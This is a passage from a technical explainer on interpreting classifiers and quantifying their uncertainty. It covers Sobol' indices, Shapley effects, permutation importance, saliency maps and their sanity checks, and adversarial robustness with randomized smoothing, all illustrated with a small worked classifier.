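Analysts cannot calculate the averages in the formulas exactly for a black box, so they estimate them by sampling. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual scheme. Analysts draw two independent tables, A and B, each with N rows of inputs. For each input i, they then make a copy of A in which column i comes from B. With d inputs, this makes d + 2 tables and N(d + 2) queries.

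A row of A and the matching row of the copy differ only in input i. Because two independent draws from the same distribution have an average squared difference of twice its variance, half the average squared difference between the two outputs estimates the variance due to input i with everything else fixed. This gives Jansen's estimator of the total index:

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(A with column i from B)]² / Var(Y).

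For example, if a row of A is (1, 1) and the matching row of B is (0, −1), replacing x₁ gives (0, 1). The log-odds fall from 3 to 1, and half the squared difference is 2. Over many rows, this quantity averages 4, and dividing it by the output variance of 5 gives 0.8. For the first-order index, one compares the copy with B instead. The two share only column i, so half their average squared difference estimates the variance that remains once input i is known.

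Puy and colleagues compared eight estimators of the total index on randomly generated test functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's estimator was among the most accurate, both for ranking the inputs and for approximating the true indices. Averaging the squared derivative over the input distribution requires less computation, but the derivatives must be available. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), this average gives an upper bound on the total index if the model is smooth enough.

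### Shapley effects

The interaction between x₁ and x₂ counts towards both total indices but towards neither first-order index. Applying the Shapley value to variance gives shares that add up to 1, called Shapley effects. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) define the value of a set of inputs as the variance it explains, Var(E[Y | X_S]), and split the total variance among the inputs using the same averaging over orders that SHAP applies to a single output.

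Owen proved in 2014 that when inputs are independent, Shapley effects divide the variance of each interaction equally among the inputs involved. An input's Shapley effect therefore lies between its first-order and total indices. For the label of the small classifier, each input gets half of the interaction's 0.28 share, so the effects are 0.73 and 0.27. For the log-odds, the effects are 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1, whereas the SHAP attributions at (1, 1) were 2 and 1, because variance depends on the square of a weight.

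*Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) notes that the value of a set of inputs can be defined as the variance that remains when all inputs outside the set are known, instead of the variance the set explains. Both definitions give the same Shapley effects, and the sampling scheme with swapped columns can estimate either value.

### Sobol' indices for a single image

A global method can also explain one prediction if the analyst creates the variation artificially. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divided an image into an 11 by 11 grid and faded each of the 121 regions towards a plain background by a random amount. The inputs were the amounts of fading, and the output was the classifier's score for one class. With N = 32, the scheme took 32 × 123 = 3,936 queries, and the regions'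 total indices formed a heat map.

Fel and colleagues checked how often the highest-scoring pixel in a Sobol' map fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. For a standard network on the COCO image collection, this happened 57.3% of the time, compared with 54.7% for RISE, an earlier black-box method that used about twice as many queries. They also deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. On a scale where lower is better, the Sobol' maps scored 0.121, RISE 0.127 and a random order 0.235.

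On film reviews, with the language model BERT, the method's deletion score was 0.662, worse than the 0.531 achieved by deleting one word at a time. The random masks had removed half the words on average, often including the ones that decided the label. When Fel and colleagues removed far fewer words, the score improved to 0.527. The model and the texts were the same, so the improvement came entirely from changing the assumed distribution. More recently, *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) fitted a polynomial approximation to the classifier and calculated Sobol' indices from the polynomial's coefficients.

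None of these calculations uses the image's true label. The variance in a Sobol' heat map comes from fading that the analyst added, so a large variance means that the score changes a lot when regions are missing. It is not evidence that the classifier is unsure about the original image or that its predicted label is wrong.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for a type of model called a random forest, does use true labels. One takes a set of labelled examples, shuffles the values of one feature among them, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

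importance of feature j = average loss after shuffling j − average loss before.

The loss can be any measure of error, such as the share of wrong labels. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses the ratio of the two losses instead of their difference, and averages over all possible pairings of examples instead of using one random shuffle.

For a perfect model, permutation importance and Sobol' indices carry the same information. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, with squared error and independent inputs, a perfect model's permutation importance is twice the total Sobol' index before division by Var(Y). Suppose the small classifier gets every label right and its inputs are normal, as before. Shuffling x₁ raises its error rate from 0 to 44%, and shuffling x₂ raises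 it to 20%. The formula gives the same result for x₁, whose total index is 0.87. The labels 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their variance is 0.25, and 2 × 0.25 × 0.87 ≈ 0.44.

The two measures can give very different results for a worse model. If the true labels were coin flips unrelated to the inputs, the error rate would be 50% before and after shuffling, so both features would have an importance of 0. The total indices would still be 0.87 and 0.41, because they don't depend on the true labels. Or suppose that x₂ has the opposite effect, so that the true label is 1 when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. The classifier then gets 30% of cases wrong, and shuffling x₂ reduces this to 20%. Fisher and colleagues describe this kind of case, in which a model treats a negative relation between a feature and the outcome as positive. Sobol' indices of the classifier's output cannot reveal this error.

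Permutation importance can show that a model uses a feature badly, but it is a poor guide to how often the model is right. If shuffling a feature raises one classifier's error rate from 5% to 25% and another's from 30% to 50%, the feature has the same importance in both. The error rate before shuffling does measure how often each model is wrong, and computing it requires only the model's predictions and the labels. Permutation importance is also an average over the dataset, so it does not identify which predictions are wrong.

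A Sobol' analysis can also use labels if the analyst changes the quantity being studied. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) allows the output to be a model's mean squared error. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) extends the total index from variance to any loss function, so that it measures how much a variable helps predict the outcome. Either change makes the analysis about errors, so it requires labels as well as queries to the model.

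### Correlated inputs

The variance divides neatly among the inputs only when they are independent. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in the small classifier each have variance 1 but a correlation of 0.9. Learning either one now reveals most of the other, so the first-order indices of the log-odds rise to 0.98 and 0.91. The total indices fall to 0.09 and 0.02, because each input can vary little once the other is known. An analyst who looked at only one set of indices would therefore think both inputs crucial or both dispensable, depending on the set.

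Shapley effects still add up to 1 in this case, at 0.53 and 0.47. But Owen and Prieur show that these effects, like conditional SHAP attributions, can be nonzero for an input the model doesn't use. If the output is x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, the Shapley effect of x₂ is 0.9²/2, or about 0.41.

Shuffling a correlated feature can create impossible cases, as SHAP does when it draws absent features independently. To test the effect on permutation importance, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had the same weight, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger weight. For linear models, it ranked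 them correctly. More training data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but some remained when it was strong.

Hooker and Mentch attribute this to extrapolation. The training data contained almost no examples that combined a high value of one correlated feature with a low value of the other, so the models' outputs for such cases were largely arbitrary. Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in a standard dataset of Boston house prices. They fitted a regression with interactions between pairs of features and shuffled the variable ZN, which records zoning. The average squared error rose by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. When they restricted the shuffling so that new values fitted the other features, the error rose by 0.72. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

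Fisher and colleagues define a restricted form of shuffling that swaps a feature's values only among examples that match on all the other features. Unlike ordinary shuffling, it measures how much the model relies on information that only this feature provides. If two features are copies of each other, both get an importance of 0, even if the model would be useless without the pair. Another remedy is to retrain the model without the feature, but this measures what the training method can achieve without that feature, and an auditor with only query access cannot retrain the model.

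### When propagating input uncertainty is enough

One could reasonably object that sensitivity analysis already quantifies uncertainty, since it begins with a distribution of possible outputs. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin et al., 2026) lists the link between Sobol' indices and Shapley values among existing ways of attributing predictive uncertainty to features. Whether the output's variance is uncertainty about a prediction depends on where the input distribution came from.

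If the distribution describes a population of patients, the variance of 5 in the small classifier's log-odds measures how much patients differ from one another. If a doctor knows a patient's x₁ and x₂ exactly, the classifier's output for that patient has no variance, though it may still be wrong.

If the distribution describes measurement error, the spread does apply to one patient. Suppose the instruments recorded (1, 1), and the true values are independently and normally distributed around the recorded ones with a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds then have a mean of 3 and a variance of 5, and there is a 9% chance that the classifier would give the other label if it received the true values. The Sobol' indices, 0.8 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, show that measuring x₁ more precisely would help more. Halving the standard deviation of the error in x₁ would reduce the 9% chance to 1.7%, while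 doing the same for x₂ would reduce it only to 7.3%.

This 9% does quantify uncertainty, but it is not the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. It would be the same if all the log-odds were halved, or if the classifier had learned a rule that doesn't hold at this hospital. Saltelli and colleagues state that propagating the inputs' uncertainty captures all of the output's uncertainty only if the model itself adds none.

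This is enough for some purposes, such as when an engineer trusts a model of a well-understood physical process and knows each sensor's error from the manufacturer's tests. Likewise, if the small classifier is calibrated on exact measurements, its average probability over the possible true values, about 0.85, is a better estimate than the 0.953 it gives for the recorded values. But this correction is wrong for a classifier that learned from readings with the same amount of error and is calibrated on them, because its confidence already reflects the error and propagating the error would count it twice.

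The analyst can also let the model vary. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) treats the decisions in a data analysis as inputs and relates their importance to first-order and total Sobol' indices. A developer could similarly retrain a classifier with different architectures or training samples and include these choices in the variance. The variance would then reflect only the alternatives the developer included. If every version had learned from the same mislabelled scans, they could all make the same mistake, which would not add to the variance.

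## What do saliency maps show?

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that matter most to a classifier's output, usually as a heat map laid over an image. The Sobol' heat maps of Fel and colleagues are saliency maps, and each takes thousands of queries to compute. Most saliency maps are computed from gradients instead, which requires access to the network's internals but far fewer passes through it. The same calculations work for inputs other than images, such as gene measurements or the atoms of a molecule.

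### Input gradients

The simplest map is the gradient of an output S with respect to the input x:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Each entry is the rate at which S changes as one pixel or feature changes and the others stay the same. S can be a logit, the log-odds or a probability, and the choice affects the map. For the small classifier z = 2x₁ + x₂, the gradient of the log-odds is (2, 1) at every input. For the probability p, the chain rule gives

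∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ.

At (1, 1), p is 0.953 and p(1 − p) is about 0.045, so the gradient is about (0.090, 0.045). At (0, 0), where the classifier is undecided, the gradient is (0.5, 0.25). The gradient is smaller at (1, 1) because the probability is nearly saturated, so close to 1 that small changes in the input hardly change it.

A faint map of the probability can therefore come from high confidence, but it doesn't show whether that confidence is justified. Suppose a developer doubles all the log-odds. The predicted labels don't change, so the classifier makes the same mistakes. Its confidence at (1, 1) rises to 0.998, and the gradient shrinks to about (0.010, 0.005), about a ninth of its original size. If the original classifier was calibrated, the new one is overconfident, and its overconfidence makes the map fainter.

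Users often can't see the difference in brightness because software commonly rescales each map. For example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) normalises maps to the range −1 to 1. Dividing each of the small classifier's gradients by its largest entry always gives (1, 0.5).

### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that accounts for the output's entire change from a baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, even though moving x from its baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

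Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the result by the change in each feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, one evaluates the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. In the example above, x gets an attribution of 1. For the small classifier, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the attributions are 2 and 1 for the log-odds and 0.302 and 0.151 for the probability, almost the same as SHAP's. But the two methods can differ. If the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values attribute ½ to each feature.

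Like SHAP, the method is complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to it.

Integrated gradients depend on the baseline and the path. If we subtract 1 from every feature and adjust the small classifier so that its predictions stay the same, the input (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero now assign zero to both features. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrated this effect on handwritten digits by encoding pixels from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for another, so that zero meant black in the first encoding and white in the second. The effect disappeared when the baseline was a black image in both. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) compared a straight path with one that stays closer to real genetic data. The two paths produced rankings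 of genetic variants with a correlation of only 0.41, and their top 100 variants overlapped by 38%.

SmoothGrad reduces visual noise by averaging a map over N copies of the input, each with random noise gᵢ added:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + gᵢ), where gᵢ ~ N(0, σ²).

If σ is 1 and N is large, the small classifier's probability gradient at (1, 1) rises from (0.090, 0.045) to about (0.159, 0.079), because many of the noisy copies fall where the probability is less saturated. The spread of the gradients among the copies is not a reliable measure of uncertainty. For the log-odds, every copy has the gradient (2, 1), so the spread is zero even if the predicted label is wrong.

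The noise may also change the prediction. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) show an example in which changing each pixel by at most 0.05 made the network mislabel about half of the copies. They therefore recommend judging a map's stability only on nearby inputs with similar logits, since otherwise one may blame the explanation method for a change in the network's response.

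### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Many image networks end with a step called global average pooling. The last convolutional layer produces several grids of numbers, called activation maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Write Aᵏ(i, j) for the value of grid k at position (i, j), and n for the number of positions. The network averages each grid and computes the logit of class c as a weighted sum of the averages plus a constant:

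s_c = b_c + Σₖ wₖᶜ · (1/n) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏ(i, j).

A class activation map, or CAM, applies the same weights at each position without averaging:

M_c(i, j) = Σₖ wₖᶜ Aᵏ(i, j).

Averaging M_c over all positions and changing the order of the two sums gives

(1/n) Σᵢⱼ M_c(i, j) = s_c − b_c.

The average of the map is therefore the class's logit, up to a constant. Subtracting the map for "no pneumonia" from the map for "pneumonia" gives a map whose average is the log-odds, again up to a constant. Suppose this constant is 0 and the map has only four positions. A map with values 9, 1, 1 and 1 and a map with values 3, 3, 3 and 3 both average 3, so both correspond to a probability of 0.953. A doctor who takes strong values in the map as a second reason to believe the 0.953 counts the same evidence twice. If the network is overconfident and its log-odds are too high, the map's values are too high by the same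 amount on average.

As the two examples show, the score does not determine the map's layout, so the layout could in principle carry further information. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the concentration of the maps was nearly unrelated to the classifier's margin when the classifier reported a finding. This shows that the layout differs from the score, but it does not show that the layout is informative about errors.

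Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks that don't end in global average pooling. It replaces the weights with average gradients and removes negative values at the end:

αₖ = (1/n) Σᵢⱼ ∂s_c/∂Aᵏ(i, j), and L_c(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(i, j)).

*Preserve my Heritage* (2026) uses Grad-CAM to check whether a network that detects damage to cultural artefacts relies on relevant parts of the object. If the network ends in global average pooling, each derivative equals wₖᶜ/n, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map divided by n, without its negative values. Without those values, the score can no longer be recovered from the map. For example, a class activation map with values 10, 4, −1 and −1 averages 3, but it averages 3.5 when the negative values are set to zero. Removing the negative values also hides any regions that counted against the diagnosis.

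### Adding the same function to every logit

Developers often compute these maps from a single class's logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the gradient of a single logit can be almost anything. Take any function g(x) and add it to the logit of every class. Softmax then multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels:

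exp(sᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + g) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

All the probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇sᵢ to ∇sᵢ + ∇g.

For example, the small classifier can have two logits, s₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ for label 1 and s₀ = 0 for label 0. Adding g = −2x₁ to both gives s₁ = x₂ and s₀ = −2x₁. Their difference is still 2x₁ + x₂, so every probability and error stays the same. But the gradient of s₁ is now (0, 1), which makes x₁ look irrelevant, although it has twice the weight of x₂.

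Without further assumptions about the networks, gradient maps therefore cannot show which of two classifiers to trust. Suppose one pneumonia classifier is accurate and another is useless. Let g be the useless classifier's pneumonia logit minus the accurate one's, and add g to all the accurate classifier's logits. The accurate classifier keeps its accuracy and calibration, but its pneumonia logit, and hence its gradient map for pneumonia, now matches the useless classifier's on every possible scan.

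*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem on VGG19, a standard image network, by altering the network without changing its output probabilities. Heat maps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while those computed from its probabilities were the same as before.

Using probabilities works because their gradients depend only on differences between logits:

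∇pᵢ = pᵢ · (∇sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇sⱼ).

If ∇g is added to every ∇s, it cancels because the probabilities sum to 1. The gradient of the log-odds is unaffected by g for the same reason. A common test of saliency maps deletes the highlighted pixels and measures the change in the output. If that output is a logit, g can affect the result, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy instead.

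The logit maps of ordinary networks often look sensible despite all this. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that training happens to make exp(sᵢ(x)) roughly proportional to how common an image x is within class i. The gradient would then show which changes make an image more typical of its class, rather than what separates that class from the others. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an added term that strengthened the relation. Strengthening it improved the gradient maps, and weakening it made them worse. In the main experiment, the network with the better maps classified 72.2% of images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary one, although other settings reduced accuracy less.

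### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic test for saliency methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

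With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several groups of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original ones. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature, and integrated gradients multiplies by the feature's distance from a baseline, so a black background stays blank whatever the gradients are.

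In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Yet integrated gradients still traced the shapes of handwritten digits, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate ones. A classifier that has learned nothing useful can therefore still produce a map that highlights the right object.

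Researchers have since disputed how much the weight test proves. A map of pure noise would pass it, because it would change after randomisation whatever the network did. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, and that the effect depends on the method of randomisation. If so, a map might change because of the added noise rather than because it had reflected what the network learned.

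When a test randomises layers from the output down, the earlier layers keep their trained weights for most of the test, so some similarity between the maps is legitimate. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises this design, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the criticism and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. Sarpong and Commey consider such tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a particular task.

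Gradients change as a network learns. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) followed a network that sorts elliptic curves into two classes using one number for each prime. The average logit gradients were noise after the first pass through the training data, but by the seventh pass they were concentrated on the small primes.

### A classifier of 33 tumour types

*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, 2026) shows that an explanation can easily look right without depending on training. The paper's classifier identified 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes and was right on 93.1% of test cases. Gradient × input picked out well-known markers of the tissue of origin, such as KLK3, the gene for the protein measured in prostate cancer screening. Its top genes also had 54 statistically significant associations with published gene signatures, compared with an average of 14.9 for random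 genes of similar activity. Many biologists would take these results as confirmation that the network had learned real biology.

But attributions from untrained networks also gave significant associations that matched the tissue, and so did ranking genes by average activity. So the associations came at least partly from the data, in which each tissue has its own very active genes.

Grundy then replaced the values of the ten top-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how far the classifier's margin fell.

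| How the ten genes were chosen | Fall in margin, in logits |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient × input | 28.6 |
| Attributions of an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | less than 1 |
| Random genes of similar activity | less than 1 |

This test separates the trained network's attributions from the others, so they contain real information about the model. Still, a ranking that involved no training achieved about 70% of the effect. The plain gradient, which passed the 2018 test, found genes that hardly mattered here, probably because it measures the effect of a small change in a gene's activity, however little that activity contributes.

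The top genes also varied between networks with different random starting weights. Grundy measured the overlap between two networks' lists with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The index averaged 0.23, which for two lists of ten genes would mean about four in common.

The size of a fall in logits does not show how strong the evidence is on its own, because it depends on how the logits are scaled. A fall of 28.6 logits divides the odds by more than a trillion, but temperature scaling with T = 2 would halve the fall without changing any diagnosis.

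### Molecular models with known rules

Nobody knows exactly which genes the tumour classifier uses, so it is hard to tell a bad explanation from a correct explanation of a strange model. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects one group of atoms in a molecule. They tested every network on more than five million molecules without its group, and on molecules with it, and found no errors. They then checked whether explanation methods ranked the group's atoms above the molecule's other atoms. AUROC here measures the quality of that ranking, not the ability to detect wrong predictions.

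Each network was given two alternative final steps. With the first, the output could grow without limit, and plain gradients scored 0.972 and integrated gradients 0.971. With the second, the output was always exactly 0 or 1 for real molecules. Plain gradients then fell to 0.500, no better than chance, because the output is flat around every real molecule and the gradient is therefore zero for every atom. Integrated gradients rose to 0.999. This is an extreme case of the small classifier's saturation at (1, 1), and it occurs in networks that are always right.

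Integrated gradients also made mistakes. For one group of atoms, about 15% of the rankings were imperfect. For another, the method assigned a higher attribution to a carbon atom outside the group than to some atoms inside it, although that carbon had no effect on the prediction. The networks' predictions were all correct, so a misleading map did not indicate a wrong prediction.

Matuszek and colleagues also built two networks that detect the same small group of atoms and make identical predictions for real molecules, although one has extra layers that pass along information about neighbouring atoms. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for the simpler network, but in only 7.6% of molecules for the one with extra layers. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the method gives the same attributions for any two networks that agree on all inputs, but these two agree only on real molecules.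 The method follows a line from a baseline input to the molecule. That line passes through inputs with fractional atoms, on which the two networks can differ. Matuszek and colleagues caution that hand-built networks can show that such failures are possible and why they happen, but not how common they are in trained networks.

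## What does searching for adversarial examples show?

Gradients describe the effect of very small input changes, whereas adversarial probing measures how large a change must be to flip the predicted label. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to cause such a flip. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an attacker can usually alter a correctly classified image so that it looks the same to a person but gets a wrong label.

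The size of the smallest change that flips the label is the robust radius:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ and x get different labels.

The label of the small classifier z = 2x₁ + x₂ flips where z reaches 0. The nearest such point to (1, 1) is (−0.2, 0.4), at a distance of 3/√5 ≈ 1.34. To get there, x₁ has to fall by 1.2 and x₂ by 0.6, in proportion to their weights. This smallest change also explains the prediction, because it shows what would have to be different for the label to change.

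### Searches that succeed and searches that fail

The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest searches, computes the gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by the same amount t in the direction that weakens the prediction. At (1, 1), it lowers both features by t, so z = 3 − 3t and the label flips at t = 1. This change has length √2 (about 1.41), so the true radius cannot be larger than that. Any successful search gives an upper bound on the radius in the same way.

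Some searches need only the predicted labels, so they work on black boxes that don't report probabilities. The boundary attack, for example, starts from an input that the classifier labels differently from the original. It then takes random steps towards the original, keeping only the steps after which the labels still differ.

A failed search proves nothing about the radius. Suppose the small classifier reported only 0 or 1. Its labels and radius would be the same, but the gradient would be zero on both sides of the boundary, so the gradient sign method would have no direction to follow. As Cohen and colleagues point out, if a classifier withstands an attack, we know only that this attack found nothing, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Finding the exact radius is too slow for most large networks. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) note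 in *CalCErt* that the general problem is coNP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently.

Certificates give lower bounds on the radius. If a program can prove that the small classifier's log-odds change by at most L per unit of distance, no change shorter than 3/L can flip the label. The true value of L is √5, which gives a bound of 1.34. If the program can prove only that L is at most 3, it certifies a distance of 1, so the radius lies between 1 and the 1.41 found by the attack. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (Dooley, 2022) compares a classifier's robustness across groups, using attacks for upper bounds and randomized smoothing for lower bounds. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) also uses smoothing for this purpose.

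### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, can certify a black box. Suppose every feature gets normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, and let p_A be the share of copies that get label A. With two classes, Cohen and colleagues prove that the majority label stays A for every change shorter than

R = s · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where p_A is above one half and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

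To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the input by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and the majority label changes if fewer than half of the shifted copies get label A. We know only that a share p_A of the original cloud gets label A, so we have to consider the least favourable classifier for which this is true. Let t be a copy's position along the direction of the shift, with the original input at 0. A copy at position t is exp((2dt − d²)/(2s²)) times as likely in the shifted cloud as in the original one. This ratio grows with t, so the least favourable classifier gives label A only to copies with t below some cutoff c. The original cloud fixes the cutoff:

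Φ(c/s) = p_A, so c = s · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

In the shifted cloud, t is centred on d, and the share of copies below the cutoff is

Φ((c − d)/s) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/s).

This is above one half exactly when d is less than s · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The least favourable classifier and the small classifier both have straight boundaries. With s = 1, the noise is as large as the measurement error in the earlier sensitivity analysis. That error had a 9% chance of changing the label at (1, 1), so 91.0% of the noisy copies keep the label. The certificate is then Φ⁻¹(0.910) = 1.34, which equals the true distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that the two are equal for every linear two-class classifier, and that smoothing doesn't change such a classifier's labels. Smoothing can change the labels of other classifiers.

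The procedure estimates p_A from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit in the formula. If 910 of 1,000 copies keep the label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.88 and the certified distance is about 1.17. With 100,000 copies, the number Cohen and colleagues used, the distance would be about 1.32 if the same share kept the label. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took them 110 seconds.

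### What the 91% means

Neither the 9% nor the 91.0% measures how likely a diagnosis is to be right. The 91.0% also differs from the classifier's confidence of 0.953, and the two numbers depend on different things.

| Setting | Confidence | Distance to the boundary | Copies that keep the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, s = 1 | 0.953 | 1.34 | 91.0% |
| More noise, s = 2 | 0.953 | 1.34 | 74.9% |
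| All log-odds halved, s = 1 | 0.818 | 1.34 | 91.0% |
| x₁ in units ten times smaller, s = 1 | 0.953 | 2.94 | 99.8% |

The share of noisy copies of an input that keep its label depends partly on the noise the analyst chooses. Halving the classifier's log-odds changes no labels, so the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example stays the same.

The bottom row shows that the distance to the boundary also depends on the units of measurement. If x₁ is a length of 1 centimetre, recording it in millimetres turns it into 10, and the classifier has to use 0.2x₁ + x₂ to make the same predictions. The distance more than doubles, although the case and the prediction are the same. The smallest change that flips the label also shifts from mostly x₁ to mostly x₂. A robust radius for medical records therefore depends on how the analyst scales age against blood pressure.

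Even when features share a scale, as pixels do, distance can be a poor guide to the effect of a change. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied mild alterations to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. JPEG compression moved the images about half as far as brightening them by 10%, but it changed 21.7% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for brightening.

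Even when a prediction is right, the certified region around the input can include other inputs for which the same label is wrong. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) points out that a certified radius shows robust correctness only if the true label is the same throughout that region. Suppose again that the true label is 1 when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. The small classifier is then right at (1, 1) but wrong at (0.5, 1.2), which is 0.54 away and within the certified distance of 1.34.

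Measuring how often certified predictions are right requires labelled examples. Cohen and colleagues found that their smoothed classifiers both correctly labelled and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3, using the best noise level for each radius.

### Are fragile predictions more often wrong?

Even if a radius is not a probability, predictions with a small radius might be wrong more often. For the small classifier, the radius is the size of the log-odds divided by √5, so it ranks predictions in the same order as confidence does and cannot reveal additional errors. In a neural network, the output changes faster around some inputs than around others, so two predictions with the same confidence can have different radii. The radius may then add information to the confidence.

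Early evidence came from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. They used an attack to estimate the radius of each test image in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, then divided each dataset's images into ten equal groups by radius. Accuracy and confidence both rose with the radius, but the networks were overconfident in every group. Calibration was generally worst on the least robust images and nearly perfect on the most robust ones. But on ImageNet, the networks were relatively well calibrated even on the least robust images. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger training set and less overfitting may explain this.

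They then used the pattern to improve calibration. During training, they repeatedly compared each robustness group's confidence with its accuracy on labelled validation images, and softened the training labels for groups in which the network was overconfident. The radius determined an image's group, but they needed the validation labels to measure how far a group's confidence was from its accuracy.

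*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) tests more directly whether the radius adds information beyond the classifier's confidence. The paper uses the boundary attack to find how much each image had to change before its predicted label flipped, then subtracts the amount typical for predictions with the same confidence and calls the result the adversarial distance. A strongly negative value means that the label flipped with much less change than is typical at that confidence, and the method sends such images to a person for labelling first.

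One of their classifiers distinguished cats from dogs but was trained without any images of black cats. They adjusted its confidence by temperature scaling and considered only images it classified as cats with confidence above 0.65. Among the first 20 images selected by adversarial distance, the classifier was wrong about four times as often as its confidence implied. For example, if the average confidence were 0.9, there would be about eight errors instead of the expected two. Other search methods found errors at roughly the expected rate. Many of the mistakes were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits the gap in the training data.

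These results are good evidence that the radius can provide information about errors that confidence does not. But Bennette and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault into each of their three test cases, and the advantage shrank as the search moved on to less fragile images. Computing the adversarial distance requires no true labels, but a person had to label the selected images to show that the error rate was four times the expected one.

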